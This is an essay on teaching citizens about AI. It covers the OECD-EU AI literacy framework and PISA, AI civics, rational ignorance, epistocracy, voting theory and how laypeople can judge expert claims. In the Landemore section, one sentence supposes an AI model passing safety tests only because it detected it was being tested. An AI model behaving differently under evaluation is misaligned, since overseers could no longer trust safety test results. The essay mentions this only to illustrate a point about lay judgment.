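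The assessment also leaves out most AI unconnected with media. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues explain that PISA concentrates on content, platforms and the AI systems that shape them, while the AI Literacy Framework covers uses outside media in more depth. Pupils taking the test will probably encounter plenty of recommendation feeds and false images, but not a system that ranks tenants or freezes bank accounts.

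Citizenship is one of the draft's five contexts for tasks, and at the highest level of taking part online, pupils try to promote transparency and social justice. In the more modest tasks suggested for this competence, pupils give feedback to a classmate, advise friends or family about risky uses of AI, and join a group chat. In another task, they adjust the privacy settings on an account. This is a useful skill, but the score measures how well the pupil handles the settings, not whether the company should have chosen better defaults.

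### What governments ask for

National programmes put more weight on use than the framework does. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education that set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils. Its stated aim was to give young people the skills "to use and create the next generation of AI technology", so that the United States stays ahead. Since autumn 2025, Beijing has required its primary and secondary schools to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. Under guidance from China's education ministry, younger children become familiar with AI, older ones learn how it works, and the oldest build with it. The guidance also bars primary pupils from independently using tools that generate open-ended content.

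Estonia's AI Leap programme planned to give 20,000 upper secondary pupils free AI tools from the 2025 school year and to train 3,000 teachers to work with them. A pupil who uses AI every week under a good teacher may well learn its weaknesses faster than one who only reads about them. But all three governments mostly want to train capable users and, in the United States and China, future builders of AI. None has made public control over AI the main purpose of its lessons.

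Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has given adults in certain roles some claim to training. As first adopted, it required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. A European Commission proposal of November 2025, which led to the 2026 amendments to the Act, would have replaced this duty with one requiring the Commission and member states to encourage such training.

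Both the original Article 4 and that proposal are about people who operate AI at work. The Act's definition of AI literacy is wider, since it includes the people a system affects. If a council buys software to rank housing applicants, Article 4 covers the officer who reads the list but doesn't make anyone responsible for teaching the applicants.

### AI civics and its charge against literacy

In February 2026 the American research institute Data & Society introduced AI civics in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era*. AI civics is public education that treats AI as a matter of rights, responsibilities and collective action instead of a tool to master. The institute wants to teach people about the ways they can already influence AI. Workers can bargain over AI in their contracts, residents can object when a developer applies to build a data centre, and parents and pupils can press a school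 district to change what it buys.

In the AI Literacy Framework, a pupil planning an essay checks her school's AI guidelines to see which steps she may use AI for. In AI civics, she would also ask who wrote the guidelines and how to get them changed.

Data & Society argues that AI literacy shifts responsibility onto individuals. Its main evidence comes from a report by its researcher Anuli Akanegbu on job training for Black workers in Atlanta. Akanegbu found that government and industry had neither clearly defined AI literacy nor specified which skills workers needed. She argues that this vagueness is useful to them because, if nobody says how much training is enough, a worker who cannot find a job can always be told to get more, and attention moves away from the shortage of good jobs. The institute thinks media literacy similarly shifted blame onto social media users for disinformation that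 platforms and a failing news industry had helped to spread.

The charge that literacy lessons shift blame away from institutions fits the PISA privacy task fairly well, and it is persuasive when the individual can do nothing useful. Even if Chantel Jones had learned to check every answer a chatbot gave her, the housing agency in Los Angeles would still have used the same questionnaire. But the charge is weaker against education in general. Teaching people to protect themselves doesn't by itself excuse the company they need protection from, and people who have learned how a system goes wrong have more grounds for complaint. Showing that the lessons shift blame would require evidence that people who take them become less willing to hold institutions responsible. Neither Akanegbu's findings nor the institute's comparison with media literacy provides that evidence.

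AI civics has its own gaps. Some of the demand for it comes from audiences at public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. They said they were anxious about AI and wanted ways to act, but people who attend such events are probably more interested in AI than most. The programme is also new. Its first partner, according to Data & Society's *AI Civics*, is the Digital Public Library of America, and the institute is still looking for organisations to help write local courses.

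Campaigners need some technical knowledge too. In the invented city with 100 housing applicants, a shortage of homes widened the relative gap between the two groups. Someone who knew how to lobby a council but had never worked through such an example might spend a year getting the software replaced, only to find the same gap.

### Three kinds of citizen

Joel Westheimer and Joseph Kahne's *What Kind of Citizen?* (2004), a study of civic education in the United States, gives teachers a useful way to sort such programmes by their idea of the good citizen. In their food drive example, the personally responsible citizen gives food, the participatory citizen helps to organise the drive, and the justice-oriented citizen asks why people are hungry and tries to change the causes.

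Westheimer and Kahne also compared what pupils learned from programmes with different aims. Pupils in one programme worked with local government on practical projects, such as finding out whether residents wanted kerbside recycling. They became more confident that they could take part in community affairs, but not more interested in politics or the causes of social problems. Pupils in a programme about social justice became more interested in politics and more likely to explain poverty by social conditions, but did not make the same gains in practical skills. The groups were small, their teachers had chosen the approach, and the surveys relied on pupils' own reports, so the comparison is only suggestive. It still gives some reason to doubt that teaching one kind of citizenship also develops the others.

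Most of Create and Manage, and much of the PISA draft, trains personally responsible citizens, who check facts, credit artists, protect their data and don't forward fakes. The framework's lessons on who benefits from AI and who loses are more justice-oriented because they cover interests and causes, but they usually stop at analysis. AI civics combines participation with justice by teaching people to use a planning hearing or a union contract and to ask why AI companies have so much power.

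The American executive order and Beijing's compulsory lessons fit the scheme less well. Both aim mainly to train skilled workers or inventors, and Article 4 aims to train competent employees. These people may also be excellent citizens, but not as a result of this training.

Personal responsibility deserves more respect than this ranking of programmes might suggest, because public debate gets worse for everyone, including the campaigners, if nobody checks what they forward. Westheimer and Kahne objected that governments of every kind like obedient, honest and helpful citizens, so a democracy needs to teach more than these virtues. It also needs to teach more than careful use of AI, since an authoritarian government would be glad to have careful users too.

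### Who decides what counts as literate?

A test as prominent as PISA can influence what schools teach. In 2014 Heinz-Dieter Meyer, Katie Zahedi and dozens of other academics argued in an open letter to Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, that it draws attention to what is easy to measure and away from aims that are not, including civic development. The OECD has also helped to write the AI literacy framework, is designing the test that draws on it, and will publish the results. Ministers in countries where pupils do badly in 2029 may therefore turn to that framework when deciding what schools should teach.

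The French philosopher Michel Foucault offers a deeper version of this criticism. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he described the school examination as a technique of power that also produces knowledge. It turns each pupil into a case that officials can compare with others and correct. On this view, anyone who defines AI literacy is already exercising power. The examiners decide what a literate person knows and judge everyone else more or less deficient, while nobody examines the companies that made the lessons necessary. The argument is a good reason to ask who wrote the definition. That question applies as much to a project manager from CodeAI, formerly the coding charity Code.org, as to a minister, since CodeAI coordinated the framework's drafting and feedback.

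But if this criticism is right, it applies to every curriculum, including one in AI civics. Data & Society would also have to decide what a capable citizen knows. So the criticism alone doesn't show that the framework's content was badly chosen. To show that, a critic has to identify something important that is missing, such as a request to an institution, which none of the 57 scenarios includes.

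The OECD and European Union have a reasonable reply. Their framework states that using AI tools is not the same as being literate about them, and does not by itself produce the knowledge or skills it describes. It includes ethical questions in every domain, including who benefits from AI and who may be harmed. Under Shape, it wants pupils to see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". A campaign needs this belief, because people don't petition to change what they think is inevitable. The OECD and European Union could add that a citizen who cannot recognise AI or describe what it does is in no position to contest it, so the framework's lessons have to come first.

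They call AI literacy a task for the whole education system and assign parts of it to teachers, school leaders, ministries, course providers and families. This addresses the complaint that everything falls on the pupil, but not the complaint about companies, because AI developers are assigned no part. That omission is natural in a document written for educators.

Perhaps the authors' best point is that a framework for so many countries has to be acceptable to governments that disagree about protest, trade unions and much else. Eleven EU education ministries took part in the consultation. The authors encourage schools to adapt the framework locally, so a teacher can add a council meeting. But a busy teacher is likely to drop optional material first, especially if an international test covers the rest.

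### One lesson taught both ways

An advanced scenario under Shape shows that little would need to change. In it, pupils analyse a navigation app that uses traffic data to suggest efficient routes, and discuss how it might save some people time while bringing congestion, noise or danger to certain neighbourhoods.

To teach skilled use, a teacher could have pupils enter the same journey into a navigation app at different times of day, compare the predicted times with real ones, and work out what information the app has. They would find that the app can be wrong about a newly closed road, and might then write advice for drivers on when to ignore it. The lesson would fit into an afternoon and make pupils better at using the app.

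To teach pupils as citizens, the class could start with the street outside the school. Suppose a navigation app sends 100 drivers down the street, saving them two minutes each, and 150 children each wait two minutes longer to cross. The drivers save 200 minutes in total and the children lose 300, a net loss of 100 minutes. If the company counts only its users' time, it will still record an improvement. Pupils can understand this without seeing any code, but they need to notice whose time the company left out.

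They would then have to check whether the app is responsible. They could count cars every morning for two weeks, ask parents at the gate how they chose their route, and find out whether nearby roadworks explain the traffic. The skilled users' lesson would help, because pupils who know how the app picks routes can predict when it will send cars their way. If the evidence held up, they would look for someone with the power to act. The company could change its routing, but the council could close the street at school hours or ban a turn, and it has to listen to residents. The class might ask the council for traffic records and take a proposal to the relevant committee.

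At that meeting they could well encounter people from the next street, who would get the cars instead, and this would probably be the most educational part. A justice-oriented teacher would then ask why a company is allowed to redirect traffic through a neighbourhood without telling anyone, and whether the law should require notice.

The teacher also has to avoid using pupils to run her own campaign. Some pupils will have parents who drive for a living and need the short cut. Under Gutmann's principle of non-repression, these pupils must be free to argue for it, and a good mark should depend on the quality of the inquiry, not on signing the letter.

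The civic version takes far more time. The class would spend several weeks on one street and one app while pupils learning skilled use moved on to chatbots and image generators. A pupil might notice that her letter is unlikely to decide what the council does, and wonder whether the counting was worth it.

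## The case that most citizens will never learn enough

Since the 1950s, economists have argued that a voter in a national election has almost no reason to study the issues, because one vote among many millions is very unlikely to change the result. Lippmann complained that citizens lack the time to follow public affairs, but on the economists' argument, even citizens with plenty of time would be sensible to spend it on something else. The argument may be weaker for local politics, where a council may hear from only a few people about any one street.

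### What twenty hours of study would earn

In 1957 the American economist Anthony Downs proposed in *Economic Theory of Political Action* that gathering information is rational only while the expected return from the next piece exceeds its cost. Even free information takes time to digest, which counts as a cost. The return depends on whether a better decision would change anything, and a single voter's decision almost never does. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, published the same year, Downs wrote that one vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" (reprinted on an economics blog by DBx, 2017). A voter gets good government however little she knows if everyone else is well informed, and her own learning can't make up for their ignorance if they aren't. Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to matter to justify the effort of learning.

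The return on studying before an election is roughly

(chance that one vote decides it) × (value of the better candidate winning) × (increase in the voter's chance of picking that candidate).

A week before the 2008 American presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, they put the chance at about 1 in 10 million.

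Imagine a voter who could spend 20 hours studying the candidates' plans for AI. She values her time at $20 an hour, so studying would cost her $400, and it would raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 60% to 80%. If that candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of studying is $10,000 × 0.2 ÷ 60 million, or about a three-hundredth of a cent. The victory would have to be worth $120 billion to her for the benefit to equal the cost.

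The answer changes if she cares about other people. Suppose the better winner is worth $100 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 billion. Her 20 hours are now worth about $113. At $1,000 per person, they are worth $1,133, and the reading is worth her time. The same reasoning applies to elections of other sizes, because a larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely but also means that more people benefit from it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues, in a passage quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters.

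By these figures, voting can also make sense when studying does not. At $100 per person, a vote for the better candidate is worth about $570 to a voter who is already sure which one that is, and voting takes her perhaps an hour. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that a very small chance of deciding the result can justify the small effort of voting, but not the much greater effort of becoming well informed.

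The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied that hardly anyone makes this calculation. In Cato Unbound (2013), he said that no more than one or two students in any of his courses had even heard that their vote might not be decisive. In Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (2013), he added that if people were ignorant because information was hard to get, ignorance should have fallen as information became easier to get. He thought that people stay ignorant because they don't know what they are missing. Somin, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Somin and Friedman on Voter Ignorance*, answers that people would study much harder if they learned that they belonged to a small committee choosing the next president. He points out that jurors already take more care than voters, although courts also require jurors to sit and listen.

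If Friedman is right, a lesson that shows pupils how much they don't know about AI might make them curious for life, but if Somin is right, they will learn the material for the exam and then stop learning about AI.

Downs also noted that some people have good reason to learn. A company that stands to lose millions under an AI law has a strong reason to know every clause. It can also afford to inform everybody else, and Downs observed that someone who supplies information can mislead people without saying anything false, by giving them only the facts that favour one side. Voters' ignorance therefore gives extra influence to those who can pay to inform them.

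### What people know about government

In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter compared Americans' answers to factual questions about politics over roughly fifty years. People did better on some questions and worse on others, but their overall level of knowledge hardly changed. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had finished high school rose from about a quarter in 1940 to about three quarters in 1990.

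This trend is a problem for the view that more schooling produces a better-informed public, especially since people with more schooling do know more about politics at any given time. Perhaps schooling helped, but a decline in political interest cancelled the gain. Or perhaps the people who stayed longest at school would have known more anyway. The trend alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it provides little evidence about civics lessons in particular.

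Recent surveys show knowledge rising and falling with the news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 35% of American adults could not name the three branches of government. Four years earlier, the center's *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) reported that more than half could not. Knowledge had fallen after two years of improvement, when a pandemic, two impeachment inquiries and an attempt to disrupt the certification of an election had kept government in the headlines. People seem able to learn these facts when the news keeps repeating them. Many later forget them, as rational ignorance would predict for knowledge they never sought.

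### What people know about AI, and what they think they know

In the largest recent test of public knowledge about AI, Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults online in July 2026 and asked them to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the average score was 48%, while 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

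The score is hard to interpret because the published summary doesn't say whether people could answer "not sure". If they couldn't, random guessing would have scored 50% on average. The sample also wasn't random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. The gap between daily users and everyone else is more informative, since both groups took the same test. Daily users were much more confident but hardly more knowledgeable. This doesn't prove that using AI makes people overconfident, because confident people may be quicker to start using it.

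In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Only 28% correctly said that a chatbot answers by guessing the next words from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. About half of all respondents knew that chatbots can make things up.

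Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers too much. That seems likely, though the survey didn't test it. Many chatbots can search the web, so the idea that they look things up is partly right.

Surveys that only ask people to rate themselves cannot reveal such mistakes. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of American adults have heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and that 18% are extremely or very confident in using chatbots. The UK government reports that 17% of British adults say they could explain AI in detail, but they were not asked to do so. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of AI literacy measures, finds only limited agreement between self-ratings and tests in studies that used both, though it describes self-ratings as useful for measuring confidence.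 A school that judges its AI course by asking pupils how much they learned is also measuring their confidence.

### Brennan's case for epistocracy

If most people will not learn enough, one response is to give more power to those who do. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which political power depends partly on knowledge.

Brennan describes three imaginary types of citizen. Hobbits know and care little about politics. Hooligans care a lot, but they follow politics the way fans follow a team and ignore evidence against their side. Vulcans weigh evidence calmly and change their minds. He thinks most real people are hobbits or hooligans, and that taking part in politics tends to turn hobbits into hooligans.

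Brennan bases his moral argument on a comparison between voters and jurors. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, or because they dislike his face, the conviction is unjust even if they followed the correct procedure, because he has a right not to lose his freedom through an incompetent decision. Voters also impose their decisions on other people, by force if necessary, and Brennan argues that those people have the same right to competence. He regards democracy as a tool that should be kept only if no other tool works better, and he suggests trying the alternatives on a small scale first.

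One alternative is an exam that people must pass before they vote, and another is extra votes for people who pass it. A third would keep ordinary elections but let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws. Brennan also describes a "simulated oracle", in which everyone votes, takes a quiz and states their income, sex, ethnicity and other demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks on the quiz, and that estimate becomes the election result.

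All of these need a test, and whoever writes it gains power over everyone else. Southern American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and the citizenship schools of the civil rights movement began partly to help people pass them. Brennan suggests letting citizens choose the standard democratically, since he thinks people can recognise competence in general even if they lack it.

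Even with an agreed general standard, the questions would be hard to write. An exam that borrowed the AI Literacy Framework's disputed claim that AI lacks critical thinking could disqualify voters who disagreed with it. The format also causes problems. In late 2024, Rutgers used a shorter quiz of eight statements, five of them false. According to Schumann, the researchers put anyone with five or more correct answers in the top group, so a person who distrusted everything and called all eight statements false would have qualified. That matters little in an opinion survey, but it would matter if the quiz decided who could vote.

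Critics also worry that poorer people's interests would be neglected. In that 2024 survey, 27% of people earning more than $100,000 reached the top group, compared with 19% of those earning less than $25,000. If only the top group could vote, the richer people would be about 1.4 times as likely to qualify. Poorer people are the ones who apply for social housing, so an AI system that ranks applicants would affect non-voters more than voters.

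Brennan calls this the demographic objection and has several answers. He says that voters mostly support what they think is good for the country rather than for themselves, and that badly informed people cannot tell which policies would help them anyway. He thinks unequal test results would be a symptom of unequal schooling, which a government should deal with directly. The simulated oracle could also give each group its proper weight. This last answer is the best, but statisticians can only weight what they have measured. A voter's income is easy to record, but whether software has ranked her is harder to record because she may not know.

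Passing a test also probably doesn't show good judgment. According to YouGov (2026), only 34% of Americans know that LLM stands for "large language model", but knowing it wouldn't help anyone decide who should pay when a model causes harm. People who know more about AI do tend to hold different opinions about it. The Next Web (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. The experts may see benefits that the public misses. They may also like AI because they chose to work on it or because they are paid well to do so. An epistocracy would give their view more weight whatever the reason for it.

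The philosopher David Estlund points out that knowing best doesn't entitle someone to be the boss, so even a voter with excellent judgment would need some further claim to authority. Brennan can reply that the majority's authority needs defending too. But his jury example supports him less than it first appears to, because courts choose ordinary people without testing them on the law, then give them evidence and time, as mini-publics do.

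### Knowing where the insurers stand

Voters may be able to decide well without learning much. In November 1988, Californians faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform from rival sponsors, including insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists. The political scientist Arthur Lupia interviewed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted, tested what they knew about the details, and asked whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure.

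In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia reports that voters who knew little about the details but knew where the insurers stood voted much like the best-informed voters. People who knew neither voted noticeably differently. Knowing one fact about an interested party seemed to give voters most of the benefit of a long course on insurance.

The study shows only that other voters managed to vote like the well-informed ones, not that the well-informed ones chose correctly. People who knew the insurers' position may also have differed from the rest in ways that Lupia could not measure. But his result does weaken Brennan's inference from "voters don't know the details" to "voters cannot choose". Downs made a similar point about parties, whose ideologies save voters the trouble of comparing every policy.

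Suppose a state held a vote on whether outside testers must examine every frontier developer's model before release. The nearest equivalent to Lupia's cue would be the developers' position. If they all spent heavily against the measure, a voter could reasonably infer that it would hurt their interests. Their support would be harder to interpret. A large developer might sincerely favour testing, or it might back the measure because smaller rivals could not afford the tests. The voter would do better to look for agreement between groups that usually oppose each other, such as a developer and a consumer organisation that has often sued it. If the measure concerned software that ranks tenants, she could compare the positions of the landlords' association and the tenants' union. Listing each campaign's main funders on the ballot would help.

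Party is an even easier cue to use, but it has been unstable on AI. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The White House had changed hands in between, which seems a likelier explanation than any change in the technology. Despite the swap, most people in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

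*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, Somin's essay on voters, argues that shortcuts cannot overcome ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Shortcuts do require some knowledge. A voter who relies on the insurers' position has to know what they said and why their interests differ from hers. That is still far less than an AI course covers, and it suggests that schools should spend more time teaching what different groups want from AI.

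### Condorcet's theorem and the shared chatbot

The French mathematician Condorcet gave another reason for optimism in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct one. If the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

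If three voters are each right 55% of the time, the chance that at least two of them are right is 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 over 99.9%. The voters need not be well informed. If one in ten knows the answer and the rest toss coins, voters are still right 55% of the time on average, and the majority of a large electorate is usually right because the coin-tossers' votes mostly cancel out.

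The result reverses if each voter is right only 45% of the time. The majority of 101 voters is then right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem therefore supports democracy only where people do at least slightly better than chance, and only on questions that have a correct answer. Whether a testing rule would catch dangerous models has a correct answer, but how much delay is worth accepting for it does not, at least in the same way.

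The assumption that people err independently is more fragile. In the Searchlight survey, 28% knew how chatbots answer. If the other 72% had split evenly among the three wrong options, each option would have received 24%, and the right answer would have come first. Instead, 45% chose the database, which made a wrong answer the most popular.

A shared AI model could have the same effect on a vote. Suppose 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time on their own. Some ask the same model and copy its answer, which is right 80% of the time. The others still decide independently.

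| Voters who copy the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | about 99% |
| 100 | about 87% |
| 150 | about 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% |

Each person who copies the model goes from being right 55% of the time to 80%, but the group's majority vote becomes less reliable. If 150 people copy the model, the other 851 still decide for themselves, and on average about 468 of them are right and 383 are wrong. When the model is wrong, the 150 copied votes more than cancel that lead of 85, so the majority is hardly more reliable than the model.

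This proportion is plausible. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of American registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and it predicts that many more will see AI-written summaries in search results. Real voters use different chatbots, phrase their questions differently and sometimes ignore the answer, so their errors would overlap less than in the table. But different models can make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same text. And on a measure to regulate AI, the voters' shared source would be made by a company with a stake in the result.

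Newspapers and parties have always caused shared errors, and so can Lupia's shortcut. If thousands of voters take their cue from the insurers' position and misread it, they will all make the same mistake. Cues make individuals more accurate partly by making them less independent, so a defender of democracy cannot simply combine Lupia's result with Condorcet's, which assumes that voters judge independently.

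### Landemore's argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies less on independence. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, varied group can be wiser than a small, able one because its members see problems differently. In one of her examples, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and another remembers marks on a witness's nose that must have come from glasses. Nobody could have known before the trial that either fact would matter. Landemore concludes that because politics is just as unpredictable, including everyone is safest.

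This argument has an exact form for numerical guesses. The squared error of a group's average guess equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose a housing tool will misrank 20 families in every 100. Three specialists guess the number will be 26, 27 and 28, while an applicant, a housing officer and a landlord guess 10, 20 and 36. The specialists' individual guesses are more accurate on average, with a mean squared error of about 50 against 119. But their guesses hardly differ, so their average, 27, is off by 7. The others' average, 22, is off by only 2, because the applicant's low guess and the landlord's high one partly cancel out.

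The example is invented, and changing one guess can reverse its result. If the landlord had guessed 60, the lay average would have been 30, worse than the specialists'. Diversity helps when people's mistakes offset one another, which they may not do. Landemore also draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which says that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost entirely from those conditions, and that the theorem has little bearing on real groups.

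One of the conditions is that members recognise a better answer when somebody offers it. The jurors in the film could do this, since they could handle a knife and think about where glasses leave marks. Citizens discussing an AI model would find it harder. If one of them said the model had passed its safety tests only because it detected that it was being tested, the others would have to work out whether she knew what she was talking about.

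## The case for teaching people to judge experts

A citizen who cannot check a claim about an AI model can still ask whether the person making the claim is likely to know. Some philosophers think civic education should concentrate on that question and leave most of the science to specialists. Their starting point is that specialists also have to decide whom to believe, because nobody can check more than a small part of the knowledge in their own field.

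### Why physicists take physics on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means having to take someone else's word for something one cannot check. Hardwig argues that a belief held this way can be rational. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has done the necessary inquiry, she has good reason to believe what the doctor tells her about a drug. Her evidence is about the doctor, and she might not understand the evidence about the drug if she saw it.

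Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long on the equipment. Five groups went through more than two million pictures to find the 47 events they wanted. Many of the authors did not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All were experimentalists who could not have revised the theory, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. A physicist who insisted on checking everything herself would never reach the questions her colleagues were working on.

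Hardwig also thinks laypeople should let the expert decide whether their objections are any good, since only the expert can tell. This is reasonable advice for a patient but less suitable for public oversight, because a developer would then rule on complaints about its own model. Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the outcome, are lying, or are covering for colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. These situations come up constantly with AI companies, and Hardwig gives little help in recognising them. He also grants that laypeople have no method for choosing between experts who disagree.

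### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Alvin Goldman is a little more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). Suppose two specialists disagree about whether a hospital's AI system misses tumours in younger patients, and a patient representative on the hospital's board has to decide which to believe. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence she could use without becoming a specialist.

She can listen to how they argue. Most of their premises will be beyond her, but she may notice that one specialist answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, though not proof. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and a company can afford to hire good speakers.

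She can also ask what other experts think of the two, including those who awarded their degrees, or count how many experts agree with each side. Copied opinions are a problem for counting, as they were for the voters who shared a chatbot. Suppose she starts with no idea who is right, and a specialist who is right 80% of the time says the system does miss tumours. The chance that it does is now 80%. If a second, equally reliable specialist agrees after working from separate data, the chance rises to about 94%. It stays at 80% if the second specialist just repeats the first one's opinion.

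Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the first expert has an 80% chance of being right, agreement from someone who agrees 90% of the time in both cases leaves that chance unchanged. Agreement from someone who agrees 90% of the time when the first is right, but only 60% when the first is wrong, raises it to about 86%.

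The representative can find out who pays the specialists. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the money distorted anyone's judgment, because companies may fund studies they expect to go well. But a reader who saw only the company-funded reports would have got a much more favourable impression of the drugs.

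Goldman thinks the experts' track records may be the best evidence. Some claims that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. Almost nobody alive in 2000 could confirm that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, the representative could ask which specialist had predicted the system's earlier mistakes. But such records are often missing, and a juror cannot go and look for them.

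Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and ends by asking what kinds of education would make people better at judging experts.

### A checklist and the people who ignore it

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers something close to a syllabus for judging experts, meant for people with a high school education and access to the web. She says they should ask whether a person is in a position to know, is honest, and responds to critics, and then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

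Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and the leaders of the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents. Signs that someone is avoiding criticism include hiding methods, going to the press before convincing other experts, and repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that connects a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Even a reader who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

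Anderson tried her method on climate change and found most of what she needed on Wikipedia. In one survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity was a significant cause of warming. Of the 31,072 people claimed as signers of a petition against this view, only about 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

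Although this research was easy, the share of Americans who believed that humans were causing global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blames misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by their conclusions. In one experiment, people saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert said the risk was high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When he said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

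Pupils could therefore learn the whole checklist and apply it only to experts they disagree with. A teacher might reduce this problem by having the class rate two AI experts before finding out what either believes. Whether such exercises affect what people do outside school is a separate question.

### Does GPT-6 Astra saturate ARC-AGI-3?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. A test is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for their results to distinguish them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

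A citizen who reads about the 99.9% and wants to know whether to believe it would first find that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses long sessions instead of cutting them off.

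She could start with the arguments on each side. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. Changing both settings nearly tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games.

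| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and now reports results from both. Neither side keeps repeating a refuted claim, so the tests of argument don't favor either one. But by applying them, the citizen has learned that the two sides accept both numbers and disagree about which one matters.

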